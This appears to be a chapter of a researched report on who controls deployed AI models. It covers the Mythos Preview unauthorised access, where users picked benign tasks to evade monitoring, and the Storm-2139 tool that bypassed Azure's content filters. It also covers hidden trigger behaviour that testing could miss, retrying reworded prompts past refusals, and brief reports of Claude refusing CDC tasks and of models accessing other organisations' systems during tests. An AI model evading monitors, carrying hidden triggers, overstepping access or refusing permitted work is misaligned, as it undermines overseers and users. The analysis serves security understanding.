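The partners sent requests to a hosted model, so they did not need a copy of the weights. Anthropic listed four services they could use: its own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon and Google also limited access on their platforms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes a "gated research preview", and Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, wrote that only a select group of customers could use the model on Google's platform. Enforcing Anthropic's rule about who could use the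 model therefore depended on accounts at several companies.

### What Bloomberg reported

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the group's access, citing documents and an anonymous source. The users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where people look for information about unreleased AI models. They used bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that AI companies had left publicly accessible.

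Bloomberg's source worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source had permission to use Anthropic models and related software because of contract work evaluating them. The group then made "an educated guess" about where the new model was hosted. It knew the format of the addresses Anthropic had used for other models, partly from the earlier breach at Mercor.

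The contractor's permission probably mattered more than the guessed address, although some coverage made the guess sound like the whole method. An address is normally useless without a credential that the server accepts. If the server checked only that an account belonged to an approved evaluator, the account could reach any model whose address its user knew. A server that also checked which models each evaluator could use would have refused the request. This is an inference, because Bloomberg did not report how the check worked, but it fits the source's claim that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

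The table shows where the main points come from.

| Point | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's source | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| Access began on 7 April, the day of the announcement | Bloomberg's source | None published; a later demonstration cannot confirm the date |
| The group guessed the model's address | Bloomberg's source | None published |
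| The group did not ask for help with cyber attacks | Bloomberg's source | None published; Anthropic's logs might confirm it |
| The group could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source | None published |
| The reported access was through a vendor's environment | Anthropic, describing the claim it was investigating | Consistent with the source's account |
| The access did not affect Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic | An early statement that it had found no evidence of this |

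Other outlets added details that are harder to trust. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* claimed the users exploited shared accounts and keys belonging to security-testing vendors. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the worker opened the model to colleagues, whereas Bloomberg described them as fellow members of a Discord channel. Anthropic's public statement supports neither version.

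If the source's account is right, the contractor's worker was an insider and the other members were outsiders. Strict checks on strangers would not have stopped them, because the request reached the server with an approved person's permission.

### Anthropic's investigation

Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had found no breach beyond that environment and that it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models. It did not name the vendor involved.

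Anthropic did not dispute that the group had used the model, and finding no spread to its own systems would not show what happened inside the vendor's. Anthropic also made this statement only a day after Bloomberg's article. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted that the full scope of the access was still unclear.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome by early October 2026, so it is uncertain how many people used the model, what they asked, when Anthropic ended their access and whether anyone else got in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) responded to different incidents, in which the company's models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

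There is also little evidence about whether Anthropic's monitoring worked. The source said that, to avoid detection, the group chose tasks such as building simple websites. A monitor that looks for requests about hacking could miss an unauthorized user who asks for a website. To catch that user, the company would have to check who was using the account and whether that person's work required this model. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it may have learned of the access from Bloomberg but does not prove this.

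### What the group gained

The group gained only the first of the five kinds of control, the ability to use the model. Someone who calls a model through a programming interface can usually write a system prompt for their own requests, so the group may have been able to give the model instructions in its own conversations, but not in a Glasswing partner's. Nothing reported suggests that the group could replace the weights, intercept other people's requests or stop the service.

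The harm from unauthorised use depends on what the model can do. A stranger with a clerk's key to the insurance company's assistant could run up a bill and perhaps look up policies, while someone with access to Mythos Preview might ask it for an exploit. Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the credential, but the exploit would still work until the software's developers found the flaw and users installed the fix.

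Keeping the model's address secret would also give little protection once someone had found it. If the contractor's account worked for the group, it might have worked for anyone who stole the password or paid the worker for help. The group chose harmless tasks because of its members' intentions and because it wanted to avoid notice. No known technical barrier limited them to building websites.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each of n people independently has a probability p of letting in someone unauthorised, the probability that at least one does so is

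P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, the result is about 18% for 200 people and 86% for 2,000. These figures are only an illustration, because the true value of p is unknown and people at one company may share bad habits. But a developer who adds partners without improving the checks on their staff should expect the risk to rise quickly. The reported leak came from a contractor who evaluated models, not from a Glasswing partner, so a count of the partners' staff would have left that person out.

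Lindner also argued that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. An intelligence service would have more resources than the group and good reason to try, but nobody has reported that one succeeded.

Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) argued that if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, the failure was colossal, and if the failure did not matter, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The first criticism is fair, because Anthropic had based its safety case on restricted access. The second is weaker, because harmless use by one group does not show what a skilled attacker could have done. Tests of the model are better evidence of the danger. Jungco reported that it completed a simulated 32-step attack in several attempts, a task that would usually take human professionals days. But Tom's Hardware noted that some older models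 could find many of the same flaws, though more slowly, which would reduce the advantage an intruder gained from this one.

### Storm-2139: selling access with stolen keys

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 had earlier made a business of unauthorised use. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. In February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint presents only Microsoft's allegations, and no final judgment appears to have followed.

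Microsoft says that in late July 2024 it found people using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with DALL·E, the OpenAI image generator it hosts on its Azure cloud. The users made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them (often for payment), and users who made the images.

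The accounts of how the group got the keys differ slightly. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had collected customers' exposed credentials from public websites. Microsoft said in the complaint that it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys, and described a pattern of systematic theft from several customers. The two accounts could be true of different keys.

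A user of the service typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, which sent it to an intermediary server that forwarded the request to Azure. The request included a stolen key and the other details needed to make it look like it came from a paying customer. If Azure produced an image, the server saved a copy and returned the result to the user. Azure billed the customer whose key had been stolen.

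The tools also helped users get around Microsoft's safeguards. Azure checked requests and results for harmful material, and it normally rewrote image requests to make them safer. De3u was meant to prevent this rewriting. It also reported when Azure rejected a request, so its makers could learn which wordings passed. The tools could also change where Azure delivered the results and replace the data in an image file that identified Azure as the image's source.

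Microsoft has publicly described this as altering the "capabilities" of AI services. In its complaint, however, the company describes altered requests, bypassed filters and altered image data, and does not allege that anyone changed DALL·E's weights or switched off the filters for other customers.

Azure's design explains part of this limit. It has one interface for requesting text and images, a second for work such as fine-tuning, and a third, the control plane, for creating and deploying models. A customer's key is a string of 52 random characters that permits "data plane (content) requests". Microsoft counts the first two interfaces as part of the data plane, so it is unclear whether a stolen key could have started a fine-tuning job. Microsoft does not allege that the group tried. The keys were not intended for the control plane.

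Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, which it says stopped the use of those credentials after September 2024. It also added safeguards and seized a website under a court order. Replacing the keys could not remove the images that users had already saved, and Microsoft expected the group to resume if it obtained more keys.

Microsoft accused three of the alleged users of unlawful access even though they did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Similarly, members of the Mythos group say they made harmless things. In both cases, harmless requests would not have made the access authorised.

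### An access rule depends on other companies' accounts

The thieves in the Microsoft case used keys that belonged to customers, who could replace them and continue working. The Mythos group reportedly relied on a permission that a contractor's worker still had. A new password would not help if the worker was sharing access, so the company would have to remove that person's permission and find out who else had used it.

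A developer can strictly limit who may use a model, but other companies often decide which of their staff get accounts, how they store keys and when they remove someone who has left a project. A careless vendor can let in people the developer meant to exclude. The Next Web described the Mythos incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's own governance. That seems right if the vendor gave its worker too much access or failed to notice the sharing. More of the fault would lie with Anthropic if it had given evaluators access to every unreleased model. Neither company has published enough to determine how to divide the blame.

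Microsoft's complaint shows that warning customers is a weak substitute for control over their accounts. The company advised customers to use named identities and roles instead of keys for production systems, but keys remained the default for most Azure services. A key proves only that the sender has a copy, so Azure could not use it to tell a customer's employee from a thief. Named identities would make it easier to see whose account someone had used, but they would not by themselves stop a contractor from running requests for friends.

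Since the incident, Anthropic has reorganised Glasswing into three tiers and lets security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. This could limit what each partner's account can do, but it would address the reported weakness only if similar limits covered the contractors who evaluate models before release.

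## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a developer alter a model after delivery?

The group that used Claude Mythos Preview reportedly got in through a contractor, but a developer might also keep its own access to a model. In 2026 the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter its language model Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access a copy of Claude once the Pentagon was running it. The government produced no evidence that it could and later dropped that argument, but maintained that the company could put unwanted behaviour into a model before delivering it.

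US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and in early March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

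### How the Pentagon ran Claude

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes the deployment in some detail. Much of the description comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In a deployment, Anthropic only provides the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor. Contractors also build Claude into their own products. The order doesn't say who wrote the system prompts or ran the gateways, but whoever builds the application normally does this work.

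Before a new version of a model goes into service, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and evaluate its answers. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those from other models and from people. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour.

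Ramasamy also declared that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Pentagon must test and approve a new version before it replaces the old one. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the contractual ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and could not directly see whether the Pentagon was complying.

### What it means for a delivered model to be static

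Anthropic describes its deployed models as static, meaning they do not change on their own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, had warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. But a model does not learn from the questions it answers unless someone uses them to retrain it, and Anthropic could not retrain a copy without access to it.

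The probability that a model gives a particular reply y can be written as

P(y | W, s, x)

where W is the weights, s is the system prompt and anything else the software adds, and x is the user's request. Delivery fixes W but not s or x. A contractor could still change Claude's answers by editing the system prompt, connecting a new tool or updating the documents it searches. Ramasamy's declaration is about Anthropic's access, so it does not rule out tampering by someone at a cloud provider or contractor.

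A static model can also begin to misbehave long after delivery. Its developer might have trained it to respond differently to a certain phrase or date, and nobody would notice until that trigger appeared. The fine-tuned GPT-4o models that misbehaved more often around programming text had such a trigger. To the customer, it would look as if someone had changed the model, though its weights would be the same as at delivery.

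Ramasamy also declared that Claude can't be updated like conventional software, because Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. This may well describe the company's practice, but other methods exist for language models in general. An adapter, for example, can change a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights in place. Someone would still have to install the adapter on the customer's machines, so it matters more who can write to those machines.

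### Four powers of a vendor

The litigation involved four different powers, and a vendor can have some of them without the others.

| Power | What the vendor needs | Who had it in the Claude Gov deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training in restrictions before delivery | Control of the training | Anthropic |
| Changing behaviour through updates | A customer that installs new versions | Shared: Anthropic made new versions and the Pentagon decided whether to install them |
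| Shutting the model off remotely | An account on the host's machines, or software there that obeys the vendor | Not Anthropic, according to its undisputed declaration |
| Refusing to supply further versions | Nothing beyond ownership of the model | Anthropic, subject to its contracts and the law |

The first power can hinder legitimate government work even when nobody intends it to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this incident, but Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the solution.

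This is the order's only example of Claude refusing a government task. It involved a different product from the one the Pentagon used, and the order does not explain whether the refusals came from the model's training or from the separate safeguards around it. The source matters because a vendor can relax safeguards it runs itself without changing the model, whereas removing a refusal that comes from training may require a new version.

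Michael described two other incidents, neither of which involved a refusal by the model. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's two restrictions. The call would have been to get permission under the contract, and Anthropic's consent would not have changed the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's machines. If training had made Claude refuse the task, it would still have refused after Anthropic consented. If Claude was willing to do the task, the Pentagon could have broken the agreement and gone ahead without calling.

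In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The records do not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or ethics. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

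A vendor can shut off a model remotely only if it has some connection to the machines that run it. A file of weights does not provide this connection by itself. The vendor might have an administrator's account, or the serving software might regularly check with the vendor and stop if it gets no approval.

In February and March, the government showed that it could cut off its own access to Claude. After Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it provides to other agencies. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls. None of these agencies needed Anthropic's help, but Anthropic may also have been able to cut off the commercial services that some of them used.

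The fourth power is to stop supplying new versions, which requires no access. The old version would keep working, but the Pentagon would get no improvements or corrections. The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted in an April order that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates. The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests it could not easily replace the model immediately.

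Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide Claude without its restrictions. A government can therefore resist a refusal to supply in ways that an ordinary customer cannot.

### From a remote switch to a poisoned update

The government's technical argument changed during the case. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He argued that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 17 March he declared that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

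Michael's next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk from model updates. In a later filing, the government said that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Its remaining fear was that the company might secretly change a future version's behaviour in advance to suit its own moral and political judgments.

This second argument is stronger. Anthropic could train hidden behaviour into a model without any access to the Pentagon's machines, and researchers still have no reliable way to find such behaviour in a large model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, made a broader case for caution in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI "reserves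 control over lawful military uses".

Lin gave several reasons to doubt the risk of a malicious update. The Pentagon tested each version on the kinds of tasks it planned to use Claude for, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. The Pentagon also controlled when it installed new versions. It had begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, but did not claim to have found any sign of tampering. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

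The testing does not remove the risk, though. Suppose the model passes on n prompts chosen at random from the work the Pentagon expects to do. If it would fail on a fraction q of such prompts, the probability of passing all n is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when q is about 3/n. After 3,000 passes, the testers could therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000.

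That is useful protection against ordinary faults, but it assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will later use. A developer who wanted to hide a deliberate fault would link it to a prompt the testers were unlikely to try, such as the name of a particular operation. The model could then pass all 3,000 tests and still fail every time that name appeared. The government had to justify its actions, and it had given no specific reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage a model, so Lin did not need to find that testing would catch such a fault.

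### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under section 3252 of the federal military code. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She held that Congress wrote it to address covert acts, and that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She warned that the government's reading would let officials apply the label to any supplier they found too difficult to trust.

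The decision also rested on reasons unrelated to how Claude works:

- Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its statements to the press as a reason for the higher risk.
- The government gave Anthropic no notice of its evidence and no chance to respond before acting. In Lin's view, the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding about remote access.
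- The Pentagon skipped steps that the law required. It did not explain why less drastic measures would fail, and Michael wrote the risk assessment himself although the rules assigned it to a different official.
- The government's conduct was inconsistent with its stated fear. The day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

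Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation relied on section 4713 of the federal procurement code, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, because the judges did not want to make the military keep using an unwanted supplier during a conflict. They also ordered both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

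On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. The National Law Review describes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in detail. Section 4713 covers the risk that anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The section does not mention an adversary, and the majority held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. It found that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation, within the meaning of the law, by training the model not to perform certain tasks.

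The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but thought this made no difference under the broader law. It also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" with the company instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It disagreed with Lin more directly on the constitutional claims, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms, not because of its public advocacy. It also found that a chance to object afterwards was enough given the need for speed.

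Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" limit it to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition, but this is probably an error, since she would then be agreeing with the majority on the central question.

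The majority's focus on effects makes practical sense. If Claude refuses an urgent task, the soldier using it faces the same problem whether the developer's motive was malice or a sincere concern for safety. But developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so this definition could cover most commercial AI. The National Law Review adds that it might also cover any supplier who can push software updates or cut off a customer for not paying. The law would then do little to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and the distinction would depend mostly on the Secretary's judgment.

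The two rulings do not conflict over whether Anthropic had remote access. Lin found that the government had conceded the point, while the D.C. Circuit based its reading of "manipulate" on what Anthropic did in training. Still, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under one law even though the company won under the other.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic also objected to having had no chance to respond before the designation.

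The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. In the California case, the government had appealed against an earlier temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

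### Which claims about access did a court test?

No court inspected the Pentagon's machines or tested whether Anthropic could log in to them. Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which is used when the important facts are undisputed, so there was no trial at which lawyers could question Ramasamy. She found no evidence in the government's records that Anthropic could disable or alter a deployed model. The government then chose not to contest Ramasamy's account.

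This establishes that the government failed to support its claim, but it is not an independent finding that Anthropic had no access. Several points still rest on the company's word, including that it cannot see prompts or risk scores and has no means to shut Claude down. However, the Pentagon had a strong motive to find a hidden connection, and it could examine its own systems or ask its contractors to examine theirs. Its failure to offer any evidence makes Ramasamy's account more credible, though this is weaker support than a technical inspection would provide.

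Ramasamy's account of the testing has slightly better support, because the government relied on it in its own arguments. But neither side showed how well the tests detect hidden behaviour. Michael's claim about calls for real-time permission rests on his own declaration. Lin accepted that an Anthropic executive had questioned an operation, but the records contain little about what the executive said.

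### How a customer could check that a vendor has no access

The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and government reviewers had authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work. Such approvals are useful evidence about a company's security, but they do not show who can log in to a particular machine today. For that, a customer would need to check the deployment itself:

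- **Accounts:** The customer would need a list, taken from the host's own records, of everyone who can change the model files, the serving software or the settings. It should include contractors' staff, since an outsider or the vendor might gain access through them.
- **Connections:** Network logs can show whether the machines communicate with the vendor. A stronger test is to block all such traffic for several weeks, restart the model during that time and see whether it still works. This could reveal software that depends on the vendor's approval, though not a shut-off set for a later date.
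- **Files:** The customer can record digital fingerprints of the approved weights and software, then regularly compare them with what is running. Special hardware can make this comparison harder to fake.
- **Updates:** Testers can try to install an unapproved version using every account the vendor or its partners hold. The system should reject each attempt and record it.
- **Monitoring:** For a component like Claude Gov's risk monitor, engineers can trace where the scores go and whether any instruction can come back by the same route.

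Each check covers only the time when the customer does it, and a new account or firewall change could later invalidate the result. The customer would therefore have to repeat the checks, preferably with people who do not work for the vendor or the host.

Even perfect results would not show what the developer trained into the model. The customer could ask for records of the training data and safety training, test the model on both unusual and routine tasks, and also give important questions to another company's model. If the two models disagreed, a person could investigate. But models from different companies may share faults, and the developer's records might leave out the change the customer is looking for.

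A customer that uses a model on the developer's servers could not make even the basic checks. A contract can limit what the developer does there, but the customer cannot lock the developer out of those servers. To get the separation Ramasamy described, the insurance company would have to run the model itself or pay a third party to run it.

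## How commanding an AI model differs from commanding a fixed-sequence machine

An intruder at an AI model's console can write new instructions in ordinary language, but can't be sure how the model will respond. Many older machines are instead fixed-sequence systems, which carry out commands from a set list in a set order, and each command has a defined effect. Spacecraft, power grids and factories depend on such systems, and attackers have taken over some of them.

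### Three fixed-sequence systems

A spacecraft is often out of contact with Earth, so its controllers upload a list of commands in advance, each with a time to run. The list might tell it to switch on a camera at 14:05:00, take a picture at 14:05:30 and switch the camera off at 14:06:00. The onboard computer carries out each command at its time and does not add to the list, though separate protective software may interrupt the sequence if something fails.

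In an electricity company's control room, an operator chooses each command as the need arises. The operator selects a breaker (a switch that can cut the current) on a screen showing the network, then opens or closes it. On 23 December 2015, intruders used such screens to cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian companies.

SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reconstruct the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The intruders emailed infected documents to staff, stole passwords and used them to reach the control network. They then took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers. Malware helped them get in and delayed the repairs, but they caused the outage with ordinary commands in the companies' own control software.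 SANS and E-ISAC count "at least 27" affected substations and consider this figure low. It probably is, because they also list 30 at one company alone.

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. These small computers run a program in a loop, reading sensors and setting valves or motors. Stuxnet altered the programs, so the controllers carried out the attackers' sequence instead of the plant's.

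Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two versions of the Stuxnet attack. The earlier one closed valves so that gas pressure built up in the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The later one raised their speed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them to 120 and brought them back up. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out early, not destroy them all at once. He also cautions that Stuxnet's effect on the plant is unclear because nobody has published how many controllers it infected.

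### Seven points of comparison

| Point | Fixed-sequence system | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of commands | A set list | Any text, though the model can act only through the tools it has |
| Knowledge an intruder needs | How the controls and the equipment behind them work | Ordinary language for a crude change, and knowledge of the business for a subtle one |
| Predictability | Each command has a defined effect | The same instruction can produce different replies |
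| Possible refusal | Only where engineers have built in a check | Possible for any request, but unreliable |
| Duration of effect | Until someone reverses the command or reloads the program | Until someone restores the prompt or the weights |
| Copies affected | The machines that the console or controller serves | Every conversation that uses the altered prompt or weights |
| How an operator confirms what happened | By checking the equipment and the command log | By checking records of the model's actions, and by repeated tests of its behaviour |

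The range of commands and their predictability are closely related. If q is the state of a fixed-sequence machine and c is a command from its list, the next state is

q′ = T(q, c)

where T is a rule that the designers wrote down. Someone who knows the rule and the list can work out the result of a whole sequence before sending it. For a language model, the weights, instructions and request fix only the probability of each reply, so an intruder who can write anything at all in the instructions still cannot be sure of the result. The February change to Grok's prompt, for example, did not stop it from naming Musk as a leading spreader of disinformation.

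Predictable commands can still have uncertain physical results. Stuxnet could set a motor to an exact speed, but Langner could not tell whether the first burst of speed would break any rotors.

Intruders usually need more specialised knowledge to attack a fixed-sequence system than to command an AI model. In Ukraine, the intruders appear to have had access for more than six months before the outage, and they had to learn three different control systems. The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet might have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus many supporting staff. The developers needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its control equipment for testing. Langner argues that they must also have tested the attack on working centrifuges filled with uranium gas, because empty ones behave differently.

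By contrast, someone who changes an assumed growth rate in a valuation assistant's prompt needs to understand company valuations but not how language models work. But the gap may narrow. Langner points out that power stations and chemical plants buy standard control systems from a few vendors, so an engineer who knows one plant can use much of that knowledge at another. Skilled attackers could also package their methods into tools for less skilled ones.

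Secrecy is a poor substitute for other protection on either kind of system. *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform to reliably secure current and future space data links* criticises some commercial space companies for relying on the secrecy of their communication protocols. Similarly, a secret web address gave Claude Mythos Preview little protection.

The number of copies of a model that an intruder affects depends on what the intruder changes. Editing one company's system prompt, for example, does not affect another company's copy of the same model. At Natanz, one of the larger Siemens controllers managed valves and sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. By September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, but the great majority had no connection to Natanz. Symantec found that an early version of Stuxnet checked in detail whether it was in the right plant before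 it acted.

Operators can usually confirm what happened more directly with physical equipment than with an AI model. A repair crew can see whether a breaker is open, and a satellite can log every command it receives and executes. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, lists such logs among the data worth protecting. The owner of an AI agent can also check the emails it sent and the payments it made, but it is harder to confirm how the model will behave tomorrow, because the owner has to infer that from many test replies. Asking the model is no substitute for testing, as Grok's conflicting replies about its own instructions showed.

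### Refusal as a limit on whoever holds the console

A breaker opens for anyone who sends it a command in the right form, but engineers can add checks, some of which work no matter who gives the command. At Natanz, valves opened automatically to release gas when the pressure rose too high, so the attackers also had to keep those valves shut. They probably did this by changing the sensors' calibration so that dangerous pressures registered as normal.

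Training may give a language model a less exact check on the commands it receives. Suppose an intruder edits the insurance assistant's system prompt to make it write threatening letters to claimants. The model may refuse, even though the instruction arrived through the operator's own channel. It cannot reliably distinguish the intruder from the operator, so it could refuse the same instruction from either.

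A model's refusal is also one of the few technical obstacles to a harmful change that the owner orders. Refusals can obstruct legitimate work too, as when Claude refused some tasks for a US health agency.

A model's ability to refuse gives little protection against a request that looks harmless. A model has no obvious reason to object if told to assume a growth rate of 3% instead of 2%, or to leave out certain sources.

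An intruder can also reword a refused command and try again. If a model refused 90% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the intruder would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version may refuse similar ones. But someone at the console can keep experimenting and save the wording that works.

A model's refusals also depend on its weights, so an intruder who can replace or fine-tune the model may be able to remove them. Refusals therefore mainly limit people who can use or instruct the model but cannot change it. Nobody can specify an exact threshold for refusals and test the model there, as an engineer can with the pressure at which a safety valve should open.

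### Why authentication protects fixed commands more fully

Authentication means checking that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members include NASA and the European Space Agency, has standardised a way to do this for spacecraft. Before that standard, each mission that wanted authentication had to invent its own method.

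CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) aims to let a spacecraft confirm that a command came from its own control centre, detect any alteration, and reject a recording of an old command. It also aims to prevent outsiders from reading commands.

To authenticate a message, the control centre computes a short code from the message and a secret key, then sends the code with the message. The spacecraft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the codes differ. CCSDS warns that encryption alone would not be enough, because an attacker might still alter or substitute data without being able to read it.

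Each message also has a number, as CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft of the standard, explains. If s is the last number the spacecraft accepted and w is an allowance for messages lost on the way, it accepts a message numbered n only if

s < n ≤ s + w

With s = 500 and w = 10, the spacecraft would accept numbers 501 to 510. An attacker who had recorded message 480 could not reuse it, even though its code was genuine. According to the Aerospace Corporation, without this check someone could resend an old thruster command and change a satellite's orientation or orbit.

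If the key stays secret and the control centre is secure, these checks cover almost every way of commanding the spacecraft. However, CCSDS leaves certain messages that manage the radio link unprotected because it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and missions can choose not to use the protection at all.

The checks also do not help against an intruder inside the control centre, because the intruder's commands get a valid code too. In Ukraine, the intruders worked largely through the operators' own workstations, so such codes would probably not have exposed them. SANS and E-ISAC found that the remote connections to the control network apparently required only a password, so a stronger login might have kept the intruders out.

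The insurance company can protect its assistant's console with a strong login and a signed system prompt, but neither would stop a prompt injection in a claimant's letter. Checking who sent the letter would not stop it either, because the sender may be a genuine customer who is trying to cheat.

A fixed-sequence machine also takes in outside information, through its sensors. A false pressure reading can make its controller open a valve at the wrong time, but it cannot give the controller a new kind of task, because the controller can carry out only the responses already in its program.

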